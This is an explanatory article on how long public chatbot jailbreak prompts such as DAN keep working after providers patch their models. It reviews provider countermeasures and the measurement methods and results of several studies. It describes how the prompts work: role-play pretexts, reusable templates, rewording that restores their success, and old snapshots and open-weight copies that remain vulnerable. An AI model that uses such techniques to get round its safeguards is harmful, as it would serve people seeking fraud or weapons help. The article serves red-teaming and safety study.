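# How long public jailbreak prompts keep working after AI providers patch their chatbots

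## What is a public jailbreak prompt, and what can a provider change to stop it?

A jailbreak prompt is a piece of reusable text that gets a chatbot to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The companies that run chatbots (providers), such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon or running a fraud. According to Science News Explores' *'Jailbreaks' bring out the evil side of chatbots*, users began looking for ways round the refusals almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. Many of them posted what they found on open forums, where anyone could copy it. How long a posted prompt keeps working depends largely on the provider, which can change several different things to stop it.

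### The prompt and the payload

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) defines a jailbreak prompt as a general template. The user combines it with a payload, which is a separate question that the chatbot would refuse if it came alone. The template usually supplies a pretext, such as a role-play or an imaginary experiment. Of the 78 prompts that Liu and colleagues took from one sharing site in early 2023, 76 involved pretending of this kind. Because the two parts are separate, a user can reuse one template with many payloads. Liu and colleagues combined each template with 40 forbidden questions they had written, which gave 3,120 test inputs.

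A general-purpose jailbreak prompt is worth sharing because writing one takes patience but using it takes only copying and pasting, and a stranger can use it for something its author never had in mind. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, found 1,405 jailbreak prompts dating from December 2022 to December 2023 on Reddit, on the chat platform Discord, on prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets. The prompts averaged 555 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. Shen and colleagues counted 803 accounts that had shared them, 632 of them only once.

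Some people collected jailbreak prompts as a hobby. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes Jailbreak Chat, a website that the computer science student Alex Albert set up early in 2023. Albert gathered prompts from Reddit and elsewhere, and visitors could add their own and vote each one up or down based on how well it worked. Some uses were harmless. A professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology told Metz that he had used a jailbreak prompt to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a basketball tournament.

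### "Do Anything Now"

The best-known early example is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, from December 2022. It was a long request in ordinary English that told ChatGPT to play a character who did not have to follow its rules. A user could follow it with a question on almost any topic.

In The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), a college student who gave only his first name, Walker, says he came up with the prompt by experimenting. He told Business Insider that it took about an hour and that he meant the character to be neutral, unlike the "evil" versions of ChatGPT that other users were making. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak* credits the first guide to a different Reddit user, on 15 December 2022. So it is a little uncertain who wrote the prompt first, but both accounts date the first posting to within about a month of ChatGPT's release.

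Within days, some users reported that the prompt no longer worked, at least for certain questions. Others changed the wording until it worked again and posted numbered versions, reaching DAN 5.0 by February 2023. Walker and others suspected OpenAI of deliberately blocking the prompts. OpenAI declined to comment to the Post. This account relies on user reports, which can't show whether a prompt failed because of a deliberate fix, an unrelated update, or ordinary variation in the chatbot's answers.

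### What a provider can change

A patch here means any change by the provider that stops a jailbreak prompt from working, even if the provider made it for another reason. Providers can make such changes at several points between the user's message and the chatbot's reply.

The deepest of them is the model itself. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model write its own responses, scores them on a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals measure safety, among other things. Training against a jailbreak prompt therefore means making a refusal score higher than an answer when the prompt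 is present.

Safety training takes a lot of work to do well. OpenAI puts each candidate model through automated evaluations, hands-on checks by its own experts, safety tests and a trial on a small number of users. Changes also interact. In April 2025, OpenAI combined several changes in one update. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the resulting model flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Outsiders see only how a model behaves. OpenAI had not proactively announced the April update, because it expected the effect to be subtle. When Shen and colleagues found that most of the prompts they had collected largely failed on a November 2023 version of ChatGPT, they could infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard but could not see what it was.

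The system prompt, the written instructions that the provider places ahead of every conversation and normally hides from the user, is much quicker to change. The April 2025 episode had nothing to do with jailbreaks, but it allows a rare comparison of speeds. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and on the Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took around 24 hours. A system prompt is easy to edit, but it is only more text for the model to follow. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes the earliest jailbreaks as attempts to override this kind of instruction.

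Hidden instructions also tend to leak, so outsiders can sometimes see when a provider changes them. In February 2023 a start-up founder got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to disclose all of its instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that, after the flattery episode, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted ChatGPT's system prompt and compared it with the one in place after the rollback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, described the change on his blog before OpenAI explained it. OpenAI announces some edits itself, and its *Model Release Notes* record a system-prompt update to one model's personality on 22 January 2026.

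Classifiers are separate models that screen the user's input or the chatbot's output and block what looks forbidden. A provider can replace one without retraining the chatbot. Early classifiers did little against jailbreak prompts. Shen and colleagues tried three ready-made filters in 2023, and the best lowered the success rate by nine percentage points. Anthropic reported a far better result on a narrower task in 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of its model Fable 5. Anthropic trained a new classifier to address the problem, and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure covers only the one reported technique, not the range of prompts on public forums.

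A stricter classifier also blocks more harmless requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that Anthropic's new classifier flags ordinary coding and debugging more often than the previous one did. Anthropic announced the change, and users see a notice when the system blocks a request and passes it to an older model. A provider could also replace a classifier without telling users, who could then detect the change only from a new pattern of refusals.

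Providers can also act against the people who use jailbreak prompts. In 2023 an OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company warns or suspends users who persistently send prompts that violate its policies, and may ban them. The provider loses a customer with each ban, and the prompt works as before for other users, so a ban is not a patch. Hardly anyone but the account holder will notice it. When OpenAI (2026) launched a programme that pays outsiders to report safety problems, it asked for reports of ways to evade bans, which suggests that it does not think bans always work.

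The most drastic measure is to withdraw the model, which is visible to everyone and cuts off all legitimate users. Anthropic did this in June 2026, after the US government responded to the Amazon finding with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that the company cut off everyone, while objecting that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. Fable 5 was unavailable for about two weeks.

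### The app and the snapshot

ChatGPT users get whatever combination of model, system prompt and classifiers OpenAI is running that day. In December 2022 the company's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told the Post that it was already updating ChatGPT's model every week. OpenAI may announce changes late or not at all. On 10 January 2026 it reduced how long one of its models reasons before answering, and accidentally lowered a second setting. It explained both changes in a release notes entry dated 4 February.

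A major version change replaces the old model with a different one, as when OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023 with what it called stronger restrictions. Metz found that a role-play prompt that worked on the original ChatGPT model worked only occasionally on GPT-4. A minor update keeps the model's name but adjusts its behaviour, often for reasons unrelated to safety, and can make the model refuse more or fewer requests. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to o4-mini after less than a week. The update was supposed to improve the length of responses, but the company's monitoring tools had detected a rise in content flags.

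Developers who build their own products on a model can choose a snapshot instead, which is a dated, fixed version that stays available after newer ones appear. OpenAI explained in 2023 that a new version may do worse on some tasks even if it does better on most, so developers may want to stay on the old one. A user quotes this passage in the developer-forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*. A general name can be switched from one snapshot to a newer one. According to documentation quoted in another thread, *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023), the name gpt-3.5-turbo was due to switch from the June 2023 snapshot to the November one on 11 December. A developer who used the general name would have got a different model that day without changing any code. OpenAI now also offers developers a name, chat-latest,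 that follows the model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists four updates to it between 24 June and 24 November 2026, at intervals of six to nine weeks.

A jailbreak prompt can therefore fail in the app and still work on an older snapshot on the same day. Researchers depend on snapshots to test old prompts against successive versions, but providers retire them. OpenAI lists its shutdown dates in *Deprecations*. The service around a snapshot can also change while it is still available. Anthropic commits in *Model IDs and versioning* to not changing a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) under an existing name, but says that the safety classifiers and request routing around the model can change. If a prompt stops working on a Claude snapshot, a new classifier may be the only cause.

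### What lies out of the provider's reach

All these measures act on the chatbot, while the prompt stays where its author posted it, on sites the provider does not own. Shen and colleagues collected prompts from 14 sources, some of them invitation-only Discord servers. A provider can ask a website to take a prompt down, but it cannot recall the text, and copies may survive on other sites or on users' own computers. Shen and colleagues also published the prompts they had collected so that others could study them, as did Liu and colleagues, which added more copies.

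A provider also loses control of the chatbot when it releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. OpenAI released two in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for teams that want to run and customise them on their own infrastructure. Whoever has a copy decides which system prompt and classifiers to use, if any. OpenAI can publish an improved version but cannot make anyone install it, so a prompt that works on a downloaded copy will keep working on it for as long as somebody keeps the file.

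### How a jailbreak fix differs from a software patch

An ordinary software patch usually removes an identified fault. If a program fails to check the length of an input, a programmer adds the check, and the input that used to break the program no longer does so on any updated machine. OpenAI says jailbreaks are different. It pays for reports of security flaws, but its rules exclude jailbreaks, with DAN as the named example, because model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Its safety programme of March 2026 also excludes them, although the company runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks.

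Jailbreaks are hard to stop partly because the same request can be phrased in many ways, as Liu and colleagues point out. A rule against one phrasing leaves others open. Brodt and colleagues say that any particular jailbreak loses effect as companies update their models and filters, but the underlying weakness persists. A classifier trained on a single reported technique probably comes closest to a conventional fix, and even there Anthropic reports a percentage rather than a complete block. The company also acknowledges that it is "probably impossible" to make a model fully robust to jailbreaks.

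Chance also matters because the same input can produce an answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next, which is why Liu and colleagues ran every combination five times on each model. Because training makes some responses more likely and others less likely, a jailbreak fix usually lowers a prompt's chance of success. If a hypothetical patch cut that chance from 90% to 10% per attempt, a user who made five independent attempts would still have a 41% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.9⁵). Whether the prompt has stopped working depends on the threshold one sets.

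## How is the working life of a jailbreak prompt measured?

The working life of a jailbreak prompt is the time from its first posting until its success rate on a given chatbot falls below a chosen threshold. Measuring it requires the posting date and a series of dated success rates. The success rates are harder to get, because nobody can go back and test the version of the chatbot the public was using on a past date.

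### Success rate, baseline and threshold

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of forbidden requests that a model answers when the jailbreak prompt comes with them. The baseline rate (B) is the share of the same requests that it answers when they come alone:

ASR = requests answered with the jailbreak prompt ÷ requests sent with the jailbreak prompt

B = requests answered without it ÷ requests sent without it

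Researchers often send each request several times and count attempts rather than requests. Shen and colleagues sent each of 390 questions five times with every prompt, for a total of 1,950 attempts per prompt on each model.

The difference, ASR − B, is the jailbreak prompt's own effect. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) call it the Resilience Gap in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They put 264 requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Quoting only the 18.65% would make the jailbreaks' effect look more than twice as large as it was.

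If ASR(t) is the success rate t days after posting and θ is the threshold, the working life is:

L(θ) = the first t at which ASR(t) < θ

The measured working life depends heavily on the threshold θ. Suppose a prompt starts with an ASR of 0.9, an update on day 60 lowers it to 0.4, and another on day 200 lowers it to 0.05. Its working life is 60 days if θ is 0.8 and 200 days if θ is 0.1. Of 55 prompts that Shen and colleagues tried on a November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 39 had an ASR below 0.1 and the highest was 0.477, so 16 still worked with θ at 0.1 and none with θ at 0.8. The higher threshold also shrinks the sample, since 18 of the 55 had not exceeded 0.8 even on the March version.

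A high threshold is useful for measuring whether a prompt works reliably on the first attempt, and a low one for measuring whether it works for a user who is willing to keep trying. A study that reports only one threshold therefore covers only one of these cases.

### Four kinds of evidence

Time online is the easiest thing to measure. It runs from the first to the last posting of a prompt or its variants. It shows that people still thought the text worth sharing, but not that the text worked, since copies stay up after a patch. Time online can also understate a prompt's working life, because a prompt may be in use before any public trace of it exists. Shen and colleagues found Discord users who asked others not to pass prompts on to public platforms.

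User votes, such as those on Jailbreak Chat, are slightly better evidence of whether a prompt works, since the voters have presumably tried it. But a vote total doesn't show when each person tried the prompt, with what payload, or on which version of the model. Old favourable votes also stay in the total after a patch.

In a replay test, a researcher runs one set of old jailbreak prompts against successive snapshots of a model. The prompts and requests stay fixed, so a large change in attack success rate (ASR) most likely comes from the model. Researchers can run the test retrospectively until the provider retires the snapshots. However, the test gives only one data point per snapshot, and it leaves out any system prompt or classifiers the provider was using in its app at the time.

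Repeated tests of the live app would be the best evidence of what ordinary users experienced. A researcher would send the chatbot the prompt with a fixed set of requests every day or week and record the answers, which could date a failure to within that interval. But the testing has to begin while the prompt still works, and the provider may suspend the researcher's account. The tests also can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in the system prompt or a classifier.

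### When nobody saw the prompt fail

Researchers usually don't observe the moment a prompt stops working, so they know only part of its lifespan. Statisticians call such a lifespan censored. If the prompt still works at the last test, researchers know only its minimum lifespan. If it works at one test and fails at the next, it stopped working sometime between the two. If it already fails at the first test, they know only its maximum lifespan.

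Take an illustrative prompt that someone posts on 8 January 2023. It works on the snapshot of 13 June 2023 and fails on the snapshot of 6 November. The first date is 156 days after posting and the second is 302 days after, so:

156 days < L ≤ 302 days

A researcher who had stopped testing in June would know only that L was more than 156 days. The data give no reason to report the midpoint of the range, 229 days, rather than any other value in it.

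Even this range assumes that users got each snapshot on the date in its name, and many did not. According to OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates*, the general model names were due to switch to the June snapshots on 27 June, two weeks after the date in the snapshots' names. OpenAI planned a switch to the November snapshot on 11 December but cancelled it. In the forum thread *Will gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 be unusable soon after 0125 launch?*, a developer quotes the new plan, which was to move the general name straight from the June 2023 snapshot to one from January 2024. Developers who used the general name therefore skipped the November snapshot, and for them the illustrative prompt would have kept working for more than a year.

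Others could have kept the prompt working longer by requesting an old snapshot by name. OpenAI committed to keeping the March 2023 snapshot available through 13 June 2024, 522 days after the posting date. Other sellers can also keep snapshots for a long time. In June 2025, Microsoft's *Model retirements* still listed the November 2023 snapshot as generally available. So a prompt's working life can vary with how people access the model.

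The starting date can be wrong too. The example starts on 8 January, when Shen and colleagues first observed the prompt family that includes DAN, but a guide to DAN was on Reddit by 15 December 2022. Counting from 15 December adds 24 days to both ends of the range. The error may be similar for prompts that a researcher finds only on prompt-sharing websites, where families appeared on average 23 days later than on Reddit or Discord.

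### The survival curve

A single working life says little about jailbreak prompts in general. To describe a whole group, one can use a survival curve, S(t), which is the share of prompts still above the threshold t days after posting:

S(t) = prompts with L(θ) > t ÷ all prompts in the group

If every prompt in the group works when its author posts it, the curve starts at 1 and falls as prompts fail. The median working life is the time the curve takes to fall to 0.5.

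Drawing the curve accurately requires the posting date of every prompt in the group, including those that failed within days. It also requires testing the prompts at short, regular intervals with the same requests, settings and threshold, and recording the date of the last test for each prompt that was still working. A replay test on three snapshots gives only a few wide ranges for when prompts stopped working.

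Prompts that still work when the study ends need careful handling. Suppose a researcher tests ten prompts 30 and 60 days after posting. Four fail by day 30. Three of the remaining six are too new to have reached day 60 when the study ends, and one of the other three fails by then. Leaving out the three new prompts gives a 60-day survival of 2 in 7, or 29%, which is too pessimistic because it throws away prompts known to have lasted 30 days. Counting them as survivors gives 50%, which is too optimistic. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the survival rates of the separate periods and uses in each period only the prompts that the researcher could still observe:

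S(60) = 6/10 × 2/3 = 0.40

This estimate assumes that the new prompts would have fared like the older ones, which is doubtful for jailbreaks. One update can stop many prompts on the same day, whereas medical patients mostly die at different times. If an update on 6 November stops every prompt, one from 8 January has a working life of 302 days and one from 7 October has 30, even if the two are equally good. Studies that plot survival curves for jailbreak prompts should therefore give the dates of the provider's updates, and preferably plot prompts from different months separately.

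### Sources of error in the success rate

Some sets of forbidden questions include many that the model would answer anyway. Shen and colleagues took theirs from 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy restricted, including legal advice and political lobbying. Without any jailbreak prompt, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions, and 96.7% of those on political lobbying. A prompt that had no effect would therefore score about 0.41 on this set and pass a threshold of 0.1. A prompt could score below 0.1 only if the model refused the questions more often with the prompt than without it, as happened with most of the 55 prompts on the November version. It would be better to use only requests that the model refuses at baseline, or to apply the threshold to ASR − B.

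A person or a program also has to decide whether each response counts as a success. Maple and colleagues point out that researchers have no standard definition of success. Some count any response that isn't an explicit refusal, some require a real attempt to answer, and some require an answer that would serve the harmful purpose. The same responses can yield a different ASR under each definition.

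Researchers usually use software to judge the responses because there are too many to read, but the software makes mistakes. Shen and colleagues used another language model, which agreed with their own labels on 89.8% of a sample of 400. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods with the majority view of three human experts on 100 responses. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 92% of the time. A simple search for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" agreed only 62% of the time, and it counted more than half of the failed jailbreaks as successes.

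Maple and colleagues' judging system was less accurate. On responses that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. It can't have flagged safe responses that often throughout the benchmark, since it flagged fewer than 19% of all responses under attack. Plain refusals are presumably easier to judge. But if it wrongly flagged even 10% of safe responses, a prompt that no longer worked would still reach a threshold of 0.1.

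Making more attempts reduces the effect of random variation. With five successes in 50 independent attempts, the measured ASR is 0.1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.21. A prompt near the threshold could therefore seem to fail one week and recover the next, even if the provider changed nothing. Requiring two failed tests in a row would prevent some cases where a working prompt is wrongly counted as dead.

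More attempts can't make up for prompts missing from the data. Somebody may post a prompt, find that it fails within a day and delete it before any researcher collects it. Shen and colleagues observed that prompts which didn't spread widely usually vanished soon after their creation, and they took their 55 main test prompts from the 11 largest families. That sample probably overstates how long the typical prompt lasts. They also tested 129 prompts from smaller families, which had nearly the same average success rate on the March version (0.644 against 0.685). This partly eases the concern about how well less popular prompts worked, but even those had survived long enough for somebody to record them.

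### The same prompt and model in a different context

The system prompt can also change a jailbreak prompt's success rate, even when the model stays the same. A researcher who tests a model snapshot has to guess the app's hidden system prompt, and Park and colleagues measured how much even an ordinary system prompt can affect the rate.

The researchers tested seven fairly small open-weight models with three automated attack methods, each of which writes a separate jailbreak prompt for every request. They generated the prompts with each model in its default state, then sent the same prompts to the same model under five system prompts that each gave it a personality, such as agreeable, conscientious or anxious. None of these personalities was meant to affect safety. There were 50 harmful requests, and without a jailbreak prompt the models answered none of them in any state. The researchers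 also set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, to zero.

The largest change was in Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta. One attack succeeded on 2% of requests in the default state, on 58% with the conscientious personality, and on between 10% and 44% with the other four personalities. With a 10% threshold, the same prompts would have counted as not working in the default state but as working with all five personalities. A personality could also lower the success rate, which fell from 54% to 2% for a different attack on Llama-3.1-8B with the agreeable personality. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate above its default level.

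No personality was consistently safer or more dangerous across models and attacks. The conscientious one raised the success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B by 56 percentage points and left another unchanged at 16%. For a single model and attack, though, the ranking was fairly stable. When Park and colleagues had each personality's description reworded ten times, the five personalities stayed in the same order by average success rate, so wording alone doesn't explain the differences.

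They also tried 15 role descriptions that users had shared online, such as "English Tutor" and "Performance Engineer", which are closer to what a real app might contain. On Llama-2-13B, one attack's success rate was 14% in the default state and ranged from 4% to 64% with these descriptions. On Llama-2-7B, it rose from 2% to between 10% and 86%.

Temperature also mattered. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the success rate of the same attack on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 20% in the default state, and made the differences between personalities smaller. Two researchers who test the same prompt at different temperatures could therefore disagree about whether it still works.

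These numbers do not apply directly to ChatGPT or Claude. The most dramatic ones come from a single attack on two Llama 2 models from 2023. On two other sets of requests, that attack didn't work on Llama-2-7B in any state, and three of the other models answered at least 90% of the main set whatever the personality. None of the jailbreak prompts came from public forums. But the experiment shows that changing the system prompt can move a jailbreak prompt's success rate above or below a threshold with no change to the model. A replay test without the app's system prompt would miss such a change, and in a live test the change could look just like a deliberate patch.

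## How long did the prompts shared in 2023 last?

Most measurements of how long public jailbreak prompts lasted concern ChatGPT in 2023. The largest dataset comes from Shen and colleagues, who recorded when people posted jailbreak prompts and ran a sample of them on three successive snapshots of GPT-3.5, one of the two main models behind ChatGPT that year. Two smaller studies tested old prompts on some of the same snapshots. Together, these studies suggest that well-known prompts mostly still worked on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and mostly failed on the November version, but we can't tell from the tests when in the almost five months between the two versions the prompts stopped working.

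### The collection and its families

Shen and colleagues' 14 sources were three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets. They held 15,140 prompts of all kinds, from which the researchers identified 1,405 jailbreak prompts, mostly by users' own tags. As a check, three people independently classified 200 of the jailbreak prompts and 200 of the others, and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

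Some of the sources cover only part of the period from December 2022 to December 2023. Jailbreak Chat, which supplied 79 of the jailbreak prompts, stopped updating after May 2023. A larger website, FlowGPT, supplied 405 and was still receiving new ones in December. The researchers stopped collecting from Reddit on 30 November and from Discord on 25 December.

Many of the 1,405 prompts are edited copies of one another, so Shen and colleagues sorted them into families. They compared every pair by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked the pairs with a similarity above 0.5, fewer than one in 200, and an algorithm then identified 131 families of closely linked prompts.

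If users keep editing a prompt, the latest version may work long after the original has failed, and the family's dates cover both. One Discord account, for example, refined and shared 36 jailbreak prompts over 250 days. But two prompts that use the same pretext in different words can end up in different families. A family's dates therefore show how long people circulated a particular text and its edits, but they are a poor guide to how long any one version worked.

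### How long people kept posting them

Shen and colleagues looked most closely at the 11 largest families, each with at least nine prompts. The time from a family's first posting to its last ranged from 68 days (28 February to 7 May 2023) to 280 days (8 February to 15 November 2023). Prompts from the family that includes DAN were posted over 276 days, from 8 January to 11 October.

Several of these spans are censored, or too short, because the collection ended while people were still posting the prompts. Four of the 11 families last appeared between 29 November and 18 December. Two of the four, with spans of 123 and 204 days, appeared only on FlowGPT and were among the newest, so a longer study would probably have recorded longer spans for them.

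Families with fewer than nine prompts made up 91% of the total. On average, they lasted 42 days and were posted by two accounts in two sources, compared with 208 days, 24 accounts and seven sources for the larger families. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts spread further and inspire more variants.

Part of the difference is arithmetic, though. If n postings fall at random over a period of T days, the expected time from the first to the last is:

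expected span = T × (n − 1) ÷ (n + 1)

Even if interest in both stayed constant over 200 days, a family with three postings would span an average of 100 days from first to last, and one with 30 postings would span 187. The observed gap, 42 days versus 208, is larger, so popularity probably does matter. But prompts from small families worked almost as well as those from large ones on the March version of GPT-3.5, so a short time online is weak evidence that a prompt was ineffective.

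The date when people stopped posting a family's prompts doesn't reliably show when those prompts failed either. Shen and colleagues suggest that DAN's family stopped spreading after October because companies kept patching it. They may be right, but the last posting came 26 days before the date of the first snapshot on which they measured a large drop in the prompts' success. Users may have run into an earlier change in the ChatGPT app, or they may have moved on to newer prompts. Five of the other families still had new postings after 6 November, the date of the snapshot on which most of the tested prompts failed.

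### Old prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5

To find out whether the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 families: the earliest, the latest, the one most similar to the rest, and two at random. They combined these 55 prompts with 30 questions in each of 13 forbidden scenarios, such as fraud, hate speech and malware. GPT-4 had written the questions and the researchers had reviewed them. They put each combination to the model five times:

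55 prompts × 13 scenarios × 30 questions × 5 repeats = 107,250 attempts

The tests used the GPT-3.5 snapshots of 1 March, 13 June and 6 November 2023. They also included 129 prompts drawn at random from the smaller families. The table gives the baseline rate and the attack success rates on each snapshot.

| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Baseline | 55 prompts, average | 55 prompts, best | 129 prompts, average | 129 prompts, best |
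|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| 13 June | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| 6 November | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

Between March and June the averages hardly changed. Between June and November the average for the 55 prompts fell by 85%.

The prompts from smaller families did slightly better in November. Three of the 129, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still had success rates above 0.8. Fifty had reached that level on the March snapshot, so at most 6% of those were still above it. Even so, somebody with the right obscure prompt could get answers to most of the questions.

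The March averages understate how well the prompts worked on more serious questions, because the model already answered many of the milder ones at baseline. The 55 prompts raised the success rate from 0.007 to 0.632 on fraud and from 0.053 to 0.517 on illegal activity, but lowered it from 0.967 to 0.896 on political lobbying. Some templates gave the model a role so narrow that it refused ordinary requests. Under one, it refused to write campaign emails on the grounds that they were outside its character's purpose.

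At least 31 of the 55 prompts in the replay test are also newer than the March snapshot. Five of the 11 families first appeared after 1 March, and the latest prompt in each of the other six is from after that date too. For those prompts, the March score shows how they would have done on a version that was already out of date when they were posted, so it can't be used as the starting point for measuring how long they lasted.

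Some prompts, reportedly including early versions of DAN, failed before March. Liu and colleagues compared successive versions of DAN in the spring of 2023 and found that newer ones succeeded more often, with the newest getting an answer in all 200 attempts. They think the older versions scored lower because OpenAI had gradually noticed these patterns and begun to ban them. But they did not follow each version over time, so the older ones might have been weaker from the start. If Liu and colleagues are right, some prompts had lost much of their effect before the first snapshot that Shen and colleagues could test, and the flat stretch from March to June describes only the prompts that still worked by then.

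### What changed in November?

On the November snapshot of GPT-3.5, the prompts did worse than no prompt. The model answered 41.6% of the forbidden questions when Shen and colleagues asked them plainly, and an average of 10.3% when they added one of the 55 prompts.

Shen and colleagues then combined the prompts that had stopped working with harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 makes, and the model still refused. They don't report how many prompts they tested this way. Since nobody would train a chatbot to withhold the answer to a simple sum, the model, or a filter in front of it, must have been reacting to the jailbreak prompt rather than the question.

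The researchers infer from this that OpenAI had introduced an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. The baseline supports this inference. It stayed at about 0.41 on all three snapshots, so the model had not become more cautious about forbidden questions in general. Mistakes in the automatic scoring can't explain the drop either. The scoring model misjudged one response in ten, but it seems to have recognised plain refusals well, because it counted only 0.7% of the March responses to undisguised questions about fraud as answers.

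It is less clear what kind of safeguard this was, or whether OpenAI aimed it at public prompts. Either a classifier that screened incoming text or further training on jailbreak prompts would produce this pattern. Broader training might also be enough, because many of the templates openly demand illegal or abusive content. A model that had learned to refuse such demands could refuse the whole message, whatever question came at the end. *JailbreakRadar* (2024), a comparison of jailbreak methods, notes that companies commonly improve safety in routine model updates without mentioning it in release notes. The November snapshot was a new version of the model with many other changes, so the effect on old prompts may have been one result among several.

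Shen and colleagues also found that rewording the prompts restored part of their success, which suggests the safeguard depended partly on the wording. It probably didn't rely only on a list of known texts. At least five of the 55 prompts date from after 6 November, so OpenAI could not have had those exact versions when it finished the snapshot. The published averages don't show whether those five did better than the rest.

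The study may have contributed to the change it measured. Its first version came out in August 2023, between the June and November snapshots, and Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI at some point before they submitted the final paper. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI used their collection to train or test a safeguard, but if it did, these prompts would have worked less well than other public prompts of the same age.

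### "Over 240 days"

People often quote another finding from the study's abstract, where Shen and colleagues write that five prompts achieved success rates of 0.95 on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that the earliest of the five "has persisted online for over 240 days". The 240 days refer to how long the prompt stayed online, so they don't show that it worked 95% of the time for eight months.

The claim combines two separate measurements. Shen and colleagues measured the success rate of 0.95 on the March 2023 snapshots of the two models. The 240 days are how long the prompt was online, and the researchers don't explain how they counted them. They might have counted from the prompt's first posting to its last, or to the end of the data collection. Either way, the number doesn't show that the prompt worked on the live chatbot on day 240, or on day 100.

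In the first version of the paper, the equivalent figure was over 100 days. Shen and colleagues had collected prompts over a longer period by the time they wrote "over 240", which suggests that the figure grew as they observed for longer. It is best treated as the minimum time that people kept the prompts in circulation.

The replay test puts some limits on how long such a prompt worked. Shen and colleagues report that the most effective prompts from the earlier snapshots were among those that fell below 0.1 in November. Counting as in the previous section, a prompt from 8 February 2023, when the longest-running family first appeared, lasted between 125 and 271 days if it worked on the June snapshot and failed on the November one. Working lives of 130 and 240 days both fit that range.

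### A second replay on the same snapshots

In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) ran another set of old prompts on the same three snapshots of GPT-3.5. The study mainly tested a new attack method and used the old prompts for comparison. For each of the 390 forbidden questions used by Shen and colleagues, Takemoto tried 24 of their prompts, three from each of eight families.

The two studies count success differently. Shen and colleagues report the share of all attempts that got an answer, while Takemoto counted a question as answered if at least one of the 24 prompts worked. By Takemoto's measure, the success rate fell from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. In November the model also answered 34.4% of the questions at least once in 25 tries without any jailbreak prompt.

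In this test, the old prompts still raised the share of questions answered in November by 17 percentage points, whereas in Shen and colleagues' test they made an answer less likely on balance. The way of counting explains much of the difference. This test tried 24 prompts on each question and counted the question as answered if at least one worked. A few working prompts are enough to keep the rate up, although a user who picked one of the 24 at random would usually be refused.

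But the counting can't explain everything. A question is more likely to be answered at least once in 25 tries than in a single try, so Takemoto's baseline should have been higher than that of Shen and colleagues. Instead it was lower, at 34.4% against 41.6%, for the same questions and the same snapshot. The most likely reason is that Takemoto's automatic judge, GPT-3.5, was stricter than the one Shen and colleagues used, a smaller open-weight model called ChatGLM. The March results also suggest this, since Shen and colleagues' best prompt succeeded 99.8% of the time on its own, while 24 prompts together reached only 77.2% in Takemoto's test. The choice of prompts may have mattered too. It therefore makes sense to compare the direction of the changes in the two studies and not the absolute levels.

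In Takemoto's tests on the November snapshot, the old prompts' success depended heavily on the topic. They got answers to all the questions on legal opinions and political lobbying, and to more than 90% of those on financial advice and health. They got answers to 10% of the questions on illegal activity and on physical harm, and to 6.7% of those on fraud. Takemoto also tried the old prompts on a separate set of 50 requests for clearly harmful help, and they succeeded with 8%. By November, the public prompts of early 2023 had nearly stopped working for fraud but could still get legal advice, which the model would probably have given anyway.

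### One prompt on two models

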